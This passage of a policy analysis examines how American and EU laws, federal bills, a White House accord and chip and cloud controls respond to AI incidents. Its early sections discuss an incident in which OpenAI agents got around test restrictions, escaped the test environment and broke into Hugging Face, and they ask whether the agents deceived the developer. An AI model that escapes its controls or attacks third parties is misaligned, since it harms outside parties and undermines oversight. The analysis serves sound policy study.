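3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

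The first three categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur at Hugging Face. A loss of control that injures nobody is not reportable under the third.

The fourth category requires no injury, but all of its conditions must be met. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They got around its restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to complete the task, without trying to hide what they were doing. The condition about testing is easier to satisfy, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt. OpenAI could argue that the incident was far removed from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

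The fourth category also has a practical flaw. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it until it has investigated, and a regulator cannot tell without a report. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law requires people to know whether deception occurred before they send the report that is supposed to help determine this.

The states would have learned little even from a mandatory report. The laws require little more than the date and a short summary, which is less than OpenAI published on its own. California separately requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. That might bring a similar case to officials' attention, but only if the company had assessed the risk.

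#### The European exemption for testing

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions".

OpenAI's test ended in the real world, but OpenAI had not planned to hold it there. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An escape from a laboratory fits that definition poorly, so the exclusion probably covers the unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the Act's duties would apply to it, and the exclusion would help OpenAI less. The break-in would still have to count as "serious", for example by causing serious harm to property.

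The American laws and the AI Act exclude the same event for different reasons. California's definition can cover an unreleased model but usually requires an injury. The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm, but the exemption can place an unreleased model outside the law.

| Measure | What must be reported | Does it cover a test before release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One of the four categories above | Yes, if the event fits a category | In force since January 2026 |
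| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | Same | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | Same | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Mostly not | In force |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Includes loss of control, with no injury needed | Yes | Bill |

#### Where the state laws came from

None of the state reporting laws was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the California and New York bills partly to the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators then moved from liability towards transparency, a year before the break-in. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by early June 2026 in response to the other two states' laws.

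That history helps to explain the gap, because the drafters wanted a light duty that companies would tolerate after a bitter fight, and so limited it to clearly serious events. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them, and largely let developers decide what the plans contain.

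#### What a wider duty would cost

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a security failure. The requirement would also cover models the public cannot use, which are often the most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. Regulators would have the power to refine the list of reportable events and investigate.

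A wider duty could discourage careful testing, because a developer that must report every surprising result has a reason to run fewer or easier tests. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for testing, let companies combine and anonymise some reports, protect trade secrets, and allow more time for events that don't need an urgent response. The minimum requirements are the most important of these, because without them the company that tested least would have the least to report.

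Reports also need to reach someone who can use them. Some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use. An agency in Illinois might therefore learn about a national security risk but be unable to pass on the details.

### The federal bills

Congress had enacted none of the federal measures on frontier developers by early December 2026. The drafts changed considerably over six months, most of all on whether federal law should override state law.

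The first was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan released in early June with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. TensorFeed reports that it would have overridden state frontier laws for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, which made it broader than the state laws, but also left out deception by a model, which made it narrower.

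#### The original FRONTIER Act

In July the same two sponsors turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) sets out three tiers of developer. The lowest covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill measures revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months and includes affiliates, so a company could not avoid a tier by splitting itself up.

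This combines a test based on the model with the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. Each tier adds duties to those below it:

- **All frontier developers** would publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department.
- **Large developers** would also publish a safety framework, comply with it, undergo an annual audit and report catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use.
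- **Very large developers** would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

The verification organisation could inspect unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only based on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

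This power is carefully limited, and it would have applied to a model still being tested. The standard behind it is less convincing because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgment. The developer would hire the organisation that makes this assessment, much as a company hires its auditor. The bill would address the conflict of interest through federal licensing of these organisations and annual reports to Congress on their independence.

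The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation, but no power to lower them appears in the summary. Raising them would exempt companies whose models become ordinary as computation gets cheaper. But if models with dangerous abilities also become cheaper to train, Congress would have to amend the law to cover smaller developers.

The original bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. It named the three state laws as examples of what it targeted. States could still have regulated deployers and protected minors. Federal officials could have restricted a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's emergency power. This limit might have prevented some uses of export controls like those in June.

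The bill is a doubtful example of a response to the Hugging Face incident. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, the Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's escape from testing in support of the bill. But the sponsors had already published the draft in June, and the file name of Trahan's summary is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

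#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or other limits in an emergency, including a loss of control. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so the bill sets no threshold.

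A company without the required switch could owe fines of $2 million a day, according to Roll Call, and one that ignored a shutdown order could owe $20 million a day. Over a year, the larger fine would total $7.3 billion, enough to matter even to the richest developers.

A switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. It is still not known how OpenAI detected the breach at Hugging Face or how quickly it acted. If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and no law had required a report, the department might not have known there was anything to stop. The bill would therefore work much better alongside a wider reporting duty. The bill would also do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

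Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators did not expect a similar Senate proposal or other AI safety bills to move soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor.

#### The three December proposals

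On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three stronger proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, for the newsletter Transformer: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the summer's drafts.

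The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Trahan put it forward without Obernolte, though she said they were still talking. Dropping the override probably makes the bill more attractive to states with their own laws, but developers lose the single national standard, one of the original bill's main attractions for them.

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release distributed by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations rather than government testers. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had listed developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" among the warnings Congress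 should heed. This connects the bill to a kind of failure, but not clearly to one incident.

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the 30-day review is less optional in practice than on paper. A developer that saw the government restrict Anthropic's models in June has a reason to cooperate with officials before a release, whatever the order says about licensing. A statute would at least give the developer published criteria and a decision it could challenge.

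The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party, so under a rule like this it could seek compensation from OpenAI without relying on older theories of negligence.

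The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities within set bounds. The center could require meaningful human oversight of research as well, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers go well beyond responding to an incident. Rules for platforms or operators could not do anything similar, because platforms and operators do not control how quickly a developer builds its next model.

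Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the Act's biggest problem. A new regulator needs time to hire people who can test frontier models, but several generations of models could appear before it is ready.

| Proposal | Party covered | Threshold | Power created | Status |
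|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Agency would set it | Emergency shutdown orders | Introduced in the House in July |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Over 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Temporary suspension or restriction | Pending in House committee in September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | Not reported | Evaluation and blocking, without binding safety standards | Proposed |
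| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Not reported | Approval before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Not reported | Embedded evaluators, safety standards, blocking, limits on pace | Discussion draft |

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

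Testing requirements also carry a risk. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a safety test, and several of these proposals would lead to more tests of dangerous abilities. The proposals would reduce the danger only if they also covered how developers isolate a model, who watches it and when developers must stop a test. The original FRONTIER Act would have required a large developer's framework to cover internal use and incident response, but the summary includes no specific standard for a test environment.

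### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made promises to the president in an accord signed at the White House. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that it includes protections against unintended system access, which is close to what went wrong at Hugging Face. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

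Descriptions of the superintelligence accord's force vary. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) calls it "morally binding," a phrase with no legal meaning, but also reports that the parties left open the possibility of later legislation. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, states that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

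The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

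These dates make the accord easier to check because outsiders can see whether a company has announced an auditor, though not whether the audit is any good. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The original FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would require large developers to undergo an audit every year, with a redacted report made public. The government would also license the organisations that check the largest developers, and could fine a company up to $1 million per violation per day.

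The accord has no such penalty. A company that missed the December deadline would risk embarrassment and the displeasure of an administration that has already restricted one developer's models. If it had told customers that an independent auditor was checking its safety, a state attorney general might sue it for deception, as eight states have sued OpenAI over its claims about ChatGPT. That suit would be about misleading customers, because the accord gives nobody a right to demand the audit.

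## The case for binding chip makers and cloud providers

A law on model developers works only when the government can compel the developer, so it does little about a laboratory in a rival country or a group that nobody has identified. Both still need computing power, which they usually have to buy or rent from a company that some government can compel.

### Why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms

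Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave the standard version of this argument in a 2024 paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Suppliers can withhold computing power, regulators can measure it, large amounts of it are hard to hide, and only a few companies supply it. Data and algorithms mostly lack these properties.

Withholding chips works because a chip is a physical object that two companies can't use at the same time, whereas a dataset or a published training method costs almost nothing to pass on. A chip maker can refuse a sale, and a cloud company can end a rental immediately.

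Computation can be counted, so a law can set a threshold for it, and many American measures use 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a typical training run. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 29,000 of these chips running for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes, so a power company would notice them. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but a frontier training run still needs a very large building.

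The earliest stages of the AI supply chain have the fewest companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories use. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, although Google and Amazon now design their own as well. The cloud market is less concentrated, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025.

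*Mapping AI Policy* warns, however, that measures to decentralise the AI industry may make enforcement harder. A government that relies on a few suppliers for enforcement therefore has a reason to tolerate their dominance, even if its competition authority would prefer more suppliers.

### Where control over chips falls short

The same chip can train a model that reads medical scans or one that makes fake nudes from photographs of people, and the seller cannot block only one of these uses. The seller can refuse a customer altogether, but it needs some reason to think the customer is dangerous.

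Efficiency gains also make computing power a weaker proxy for danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, well below the threshold. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but each reduction covers more companies and makes the training runs harder to spot.

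Some harmful tools need little computing power. An open-weight image model can run on a gaming computer, and voice cloning needs even less. Controls on large amounts of computing power are therefore best suited to dangers that only large models pose, and poorly suited to most of the incidents that have made the news.

### Checks on cloud customers

The US government was already trying to make cloud companies check their customers before the current AI boom. In December 2020, investigators disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

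The timing suggests a connection, but the order does not mention SolarWinds. It refers more generally to foreign hackers who rent American servers and then move on before investigators can trace them. Trump also issued it on his last full day in office, which could explain the date equally well.

The Commerce Department took three years to propose the rule. Its draft of 29 January 2024 also implemented part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, so a rule that began with an order about hackers now covered AI training too. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), American providers of raw computing capacity and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers used the service for large AI training. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict customers from particular jurisdictions. Mayer Brown (2024) compared the identity checks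 to those banks have done for years.

The i2Coalition (2024), a group of internet infrastructure companies, objected that a provider cannot reliably tell which customers are foreign without collecting information on everyone, including Americans. Age checks for chatbots raise the same problem. The group also complained that the draft included large fines and possible criminal penalties but no safe harbour for companies that had made an honest effort to comply. The department could address this second complaint more easily, by defining a check that counts as sufficient.

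No final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but not his own 2021 order. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the draft. Nearly six years after the 2021 order, American cloud companies do not seem to have the general duty it called for.

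A narrower duty did take effect in January 2026, as part of a decision to loosen export controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the text filed with the Federal Register include requiring the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and limiting shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Exporters accept these conditions in return for a licence, so the government has more leverage over them than over a cloud company that needs no licence.

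### Megaspeed and the chips that China could rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that American export law barred from buying a chip could still rent one in Singapore. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export.

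Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, made this gap notorious. McGuire recounts its history in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing largely on The New York Times. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked chip sales to all companies headquartered in China, a newly formed Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. The company had no customers or experience and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. But it secured a commitment from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips, which suppliers could ship without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

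Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A supplier's ability to withhold computing power from a company is seriously limited if its other customers are free to resell.

Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, twice in the first week of December. Huang had resigned in November, amid reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and returned soon after. After more than 11 hours of closed questioning in the House, he admitted that some chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was still going on. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang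 hearing*).

Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but the hearings did not establish the number. McGuire calls Huang's answers evasive. After chips have been resold a few times, a government can count them only if somebody has kept records, even if computing power is easy to measure in principle. One Republican senator wants to see the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

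#### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The government had already closed much of the gap by then. A binding rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. They also need a licence for any destination if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

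"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, which stops an operator from splitting one large customer between several buildings. But a Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

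The rule depends on what the exporter knew, and Huang has pleaded ignorance over Megaspeed. Export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to investigate, but proving what its staff suspected may still take years.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. BIS (2026) mentions neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed in its announcement and says only that the rule should stop companies from getting round existing controls through remote computing. BIS announced the rule on 15 November, five days after the Times published its investigation of Megaspeed. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and officials could hardly have drafted something this technical in five days, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

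Unusually, however, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the announcement. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This is consistent with a decision made under political pressure, but does not prove that it was.

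### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act addresses a different problem, the physical smuggling of chips into forbidden countries. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, amid reports that smugglers were getting banned Nvidia chips into China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026.

The committee's text, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted it. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include data centre inspections, a company statement, and a signal the chip sends when it comes online. The Commerce Department would choose among them.

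These options differ greatly in strength. A company's statement is weak evidence if the company itself is smuggling chips. Rehman notes that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be surprise visits, so an operator with advance notice could borrow chips for the day or hide the evidence. A signal is harder to fake if a trusted server times the chip's reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China.

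The committee also relaxed the deadlines. The 2025 version gave the department 180 days from enactment to require a mechanism, and the March text allows a year. For more advanced mechanisms, officials would have two years to complete an assessment. The Secretary could then impose a requirement within another two years but would not have to. If the bill became law this month, a basic mechanism might not be compulsory until December 2027, and a more advanced one until the end of 2030. The department could act sooner, but little in the text would make it do so.

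#### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

Foster has an interest in the bill, and he said that the company never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. The association's objection is weak regardless, because the bill requires only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, and data-centre inspections clearly are. Since December 2025, Nvidia has also offered customers a tool that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in. Tracking a chip whose owner wants to defeat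 the system is harder, and a tool for willing customers does not show that Nvidia has solved that problem.

Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which advanced chips could not operate or connect without a licence. That would come closer to a power to withhold computing, since it would also apply after the sale. It would also let whoever issues the licences shut down other people's data centres, which foreign buyers would surely dislike.

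#### Whether the defence bill will include it

Supporters are trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act is one of three measures, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chip-making equipment. The plan was under way by July, when Beijing denounced it as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

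According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, the day he questioned Huang. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval needed, and congressional leaders had already agreed to add all three measures. As of 5 December the final text had not come out. McGuire expects Congress to pass the measures by the end of the year, but the Chip Security Act is still a bill, and its wording may differ from the March version.

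Lawmakers wrote the bill and tried to attach it to the defence package before the Megaspeed scandal, so the scandal cannot explain either step. It may well explain Scott's timing. Smuggling in general is a more likely reason for the bill, although that is a series of reported cases rather than a single incident.

### Rules that follow diversion, not harmful outputs

These cases suggest that governments regulate computing power after espionage or the diversion of chips, and seldom after a model has produced something harmful.

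| Measure | Party bound | What came before it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 and its draft rule | US cloud providers and foreign resellers | SolarWinds breach, not named in the order | Order issued in 2021; rule proposed in 2024, apparently never finalised |
| California SB 1047, cloud provisions | Operators of large computing clusters | Fear of future catastrophes | Vetoed in 2024 |
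| Chip licence policy | Exporters and their Chinese buyers | No incident; eased earlier limits | In force since January 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | Exporters and data-centre operators | Reports of Chinese remote use; Megaspeed | In force since November 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters of advanced chips | Reports of smuggling | Bill |

SB 1047 is the best counterexample. Besides its rules for developers, it would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. This requirement had little to do with espionage, but it was not a response to a harmful output either, because the bill's sponsors were worried about disasters that had not happened. The same is true of the part of Biden's order that added AI training reports to the cloud rule.

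Another possible exception is the American duty to report child sexual abuse material, which binds cloud storage companies as well as social networks. However, it predates generative AI, and it applies to files that a company knows it is storing, not to the computing power used to make them.

The pattern holds, though the sample is small and all five measures are American. Neither the Grok images nor the chatbot deaths led to any of them. The two main voluntary measures of 2026 also impose no binding duty on chip makers. These are the pre-release review in the June order and the White House accord, which Nvidia signed. Part of the reason for the pattern may be that the chip seller's records are the obvious place to look when chips go missing, whereas a family that has lost a child to suicide has no reason to ask who made the processor.

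### Three harms that customer checks or tracking might have stopped

Even if both measures had been in full effect before the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, neither would have changed what the chatbots said to them. Character.AI and OpenAI are well-known American companies, so they would have passed any identity check, and a tracking system would have found the chips in permitted places. A cloud company could have cut off either service, but only after someone told it about the conversations, and every other user would have lost the chatbot too.

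Whether customer checks help against sexual deepfakes depends on who runs the tool. They would have done nothing about Grok, because everyone knew which company was behind it. They could help with a nudification app whose anonymous owner rents foreign or American servers and is otherwise very hard to find. If the owner had to show identification to rent the servers, a regulator with a court order could learn who it was, and the cloud company could refuse the same person when the app came back under a new name.

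The 2024 draft would have covered only part of it, since the draft applied to foreign customers of American providers and their resellers. An American owner would not have been subject to the verification duty, and a foreign one could have moved to a provider with no American connection. Somebody running an open-weight model on a home computer needs no cloud provider. Tracking wouldn't help in any of these cases, because the hardware would be where it is supposed to be.

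The 2021 order was designed for a large cyberattack. The SolarWinds hackers rented servers in their victims' countries, which made their traffic look domestic. Identity checks would have given investigators another lead and might have slowed the hackers down. But the checks probably would not have stopped an intelligence service, which can use a front company or a stolen identity. The malicious code also reached victims through a software update they trusted.

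Chip and cloud rules could do more against attacks that rely on a powerful AI model. If a foreign group needed thousands of advanced chips to train or run such a model, the remote-access rule could deny it rented chips and tracking could expose smuggled ones. Both would make the attack more expensive or delay it, but the group could still use a smaller model or one that somebody else had trained. In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI was entitled to the computing power its agents used, and an identity check would only have confirmed that the customer was OpenAI.

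## Whether lawmakers choose the layer they can reach, and why

Governments have seldom regulated chip makers or large cloud providers after a harmful output, even though these companies are among the easiest to find and compel. Ease of reach alone therefore doesn't explain which companies lawmakers regulate. But among the parties with an obvious part in an incident, lawmakers may still choose the one they can most easily compel. Some of the cases count against this hypothesis.

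### Ten responses compared

In the table, the "closest layer" is the one where ordinary decisions could have prevented the incident at its source. The fourth column is "yes" if the government acted on the most reachable layer among those that had some part in the incident. Ties count as "yes".

| Trigger | Closest layer | Party bound or targeted | Most reachable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes of pupils in Texas and New Jersey | Product operator | Platforms, and people who publish the images | Yes | US statute |
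| Fake Biden robocalls | Product operator | Callers and one carrier | Split | Agency ruling and settlement under older law |
| Deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine | Product operator | Product operators | Yes | State statutes |
| Grok images, India | Product operator | Platforms | Yes | Binding rules, though the link to Grok is unproven |
| Grok images, EU | Product operator | Providers and deployers | No | EU regulation, equivalent to a statute |
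| Grok images, UK | Product operator | Individual users | No | Statute passed earlier, then brought into force |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Product operator | Product operators | Yes | Canadian bill |
| Claude Mythos announcement | Model developer | Model developers | Yes | Promise (voluntary review) |
| Hugging Face break-in | Model developer | Model developers | Yes | US bills and a promise |
| Megaspeed | Compute provider | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | Yes | Agency rule |

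Seven cases fit the hypothesis that lawmakers regulate the layer they can most easily reach, two contradict it and one is split. But in five of the seven, the most reachable layer was also the closest to the cause, so lawmakers could have chosen it for either reason. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a lawmaker who cared only about reach and one who cared only about the cause would both have regulated OpenAI.

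Only five cases can test whether lawmakers choose the layer they can reach: the school deepfakes, the robocalls and the three responses to Grok. Two favour the hypothesis, two go against it and the robocall case is split, so the support is weak at best. The robocall case is split because the FCC's ruling covers callers, who are often hard to trace, while its settlement covered a carrier.

Some of the coding is also debatable. Someone who thinks Snapchat's long delay hurt Elliston Berry more than the making of the pictures would call the platform the closest layer, and the school case would no longer support the hypothesis.

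The ten cases are also not a random sample. All were widely publicised, and each is in the table because a government responded. The table leaves out incidents that led to no response, so it cannot show how often a reachable company escapes regulation. Three of the rows come from a single scandal. A larger sample would help, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that databases with different definitions of an incident may capture different types of events.

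### State laws mostly restrict users

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) is less selective, because it counts laws rather than famous incidents. It found 136 AI laws enacted by American states in 2025 through late November. Only 26 (19%) put duties on private developers or deployers. Another 65 (48%) dealt with deepfakes, mostly by restricting the people who make or share them.

Deepfake laws that ban individual conduct fit poorly with the hypothesis that lawmakers choose the layer they can reach, because the person who makes a deepfake is often the hardest party to identify, as the police found in Westfield. But these bans give companies no new duties, so companies have little reason to oppose them. State legislators may be choosing the rule that is easiest to pass, even when the people it binds are hard to reach.

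Laws in Texas and California are exceptions. Texas requires apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request. California's AB 621 makes a service, which could include a web host, liable if it knowingly or recklessly helps a deepfake pornography business keep operating. MultiState's count is also very broad. It includes laws on study groups and self-driving cars, and many of the laws it counts had nothing to do with an incident.

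The pattern shifted in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots. States under full Republican control passed eight of those 14, and states under full Democratic control passed six. Only Illinois was about to enact a safety law for frontier developers.

By the same date, states had enacted 28 laws on data centres, which are about as easy for a state to reach as any company property. These laws mostly concern electricity bills, water, permits and tax breaks. States therefore do regulate computing facilities, but for the harm they do to their neighbours rather than for what chatbots tell teenagers. Legislators seem to look first for a party visibly connected to the harm, and only then consider whether they can reach that party.

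### How concentrated each layer is

A government can identify the companies in a layer more easily if there are few of them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measures how concentrated each layer is, using business relationships, such as supply deals and investments, extracted from over 13,000 public documents. Its main measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the companies' squared shares of the recorded relationships. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score.

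| Part of the supply chain | Companies found | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies | Share held by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | 740 | 0.054 | 18 | 85.5% |
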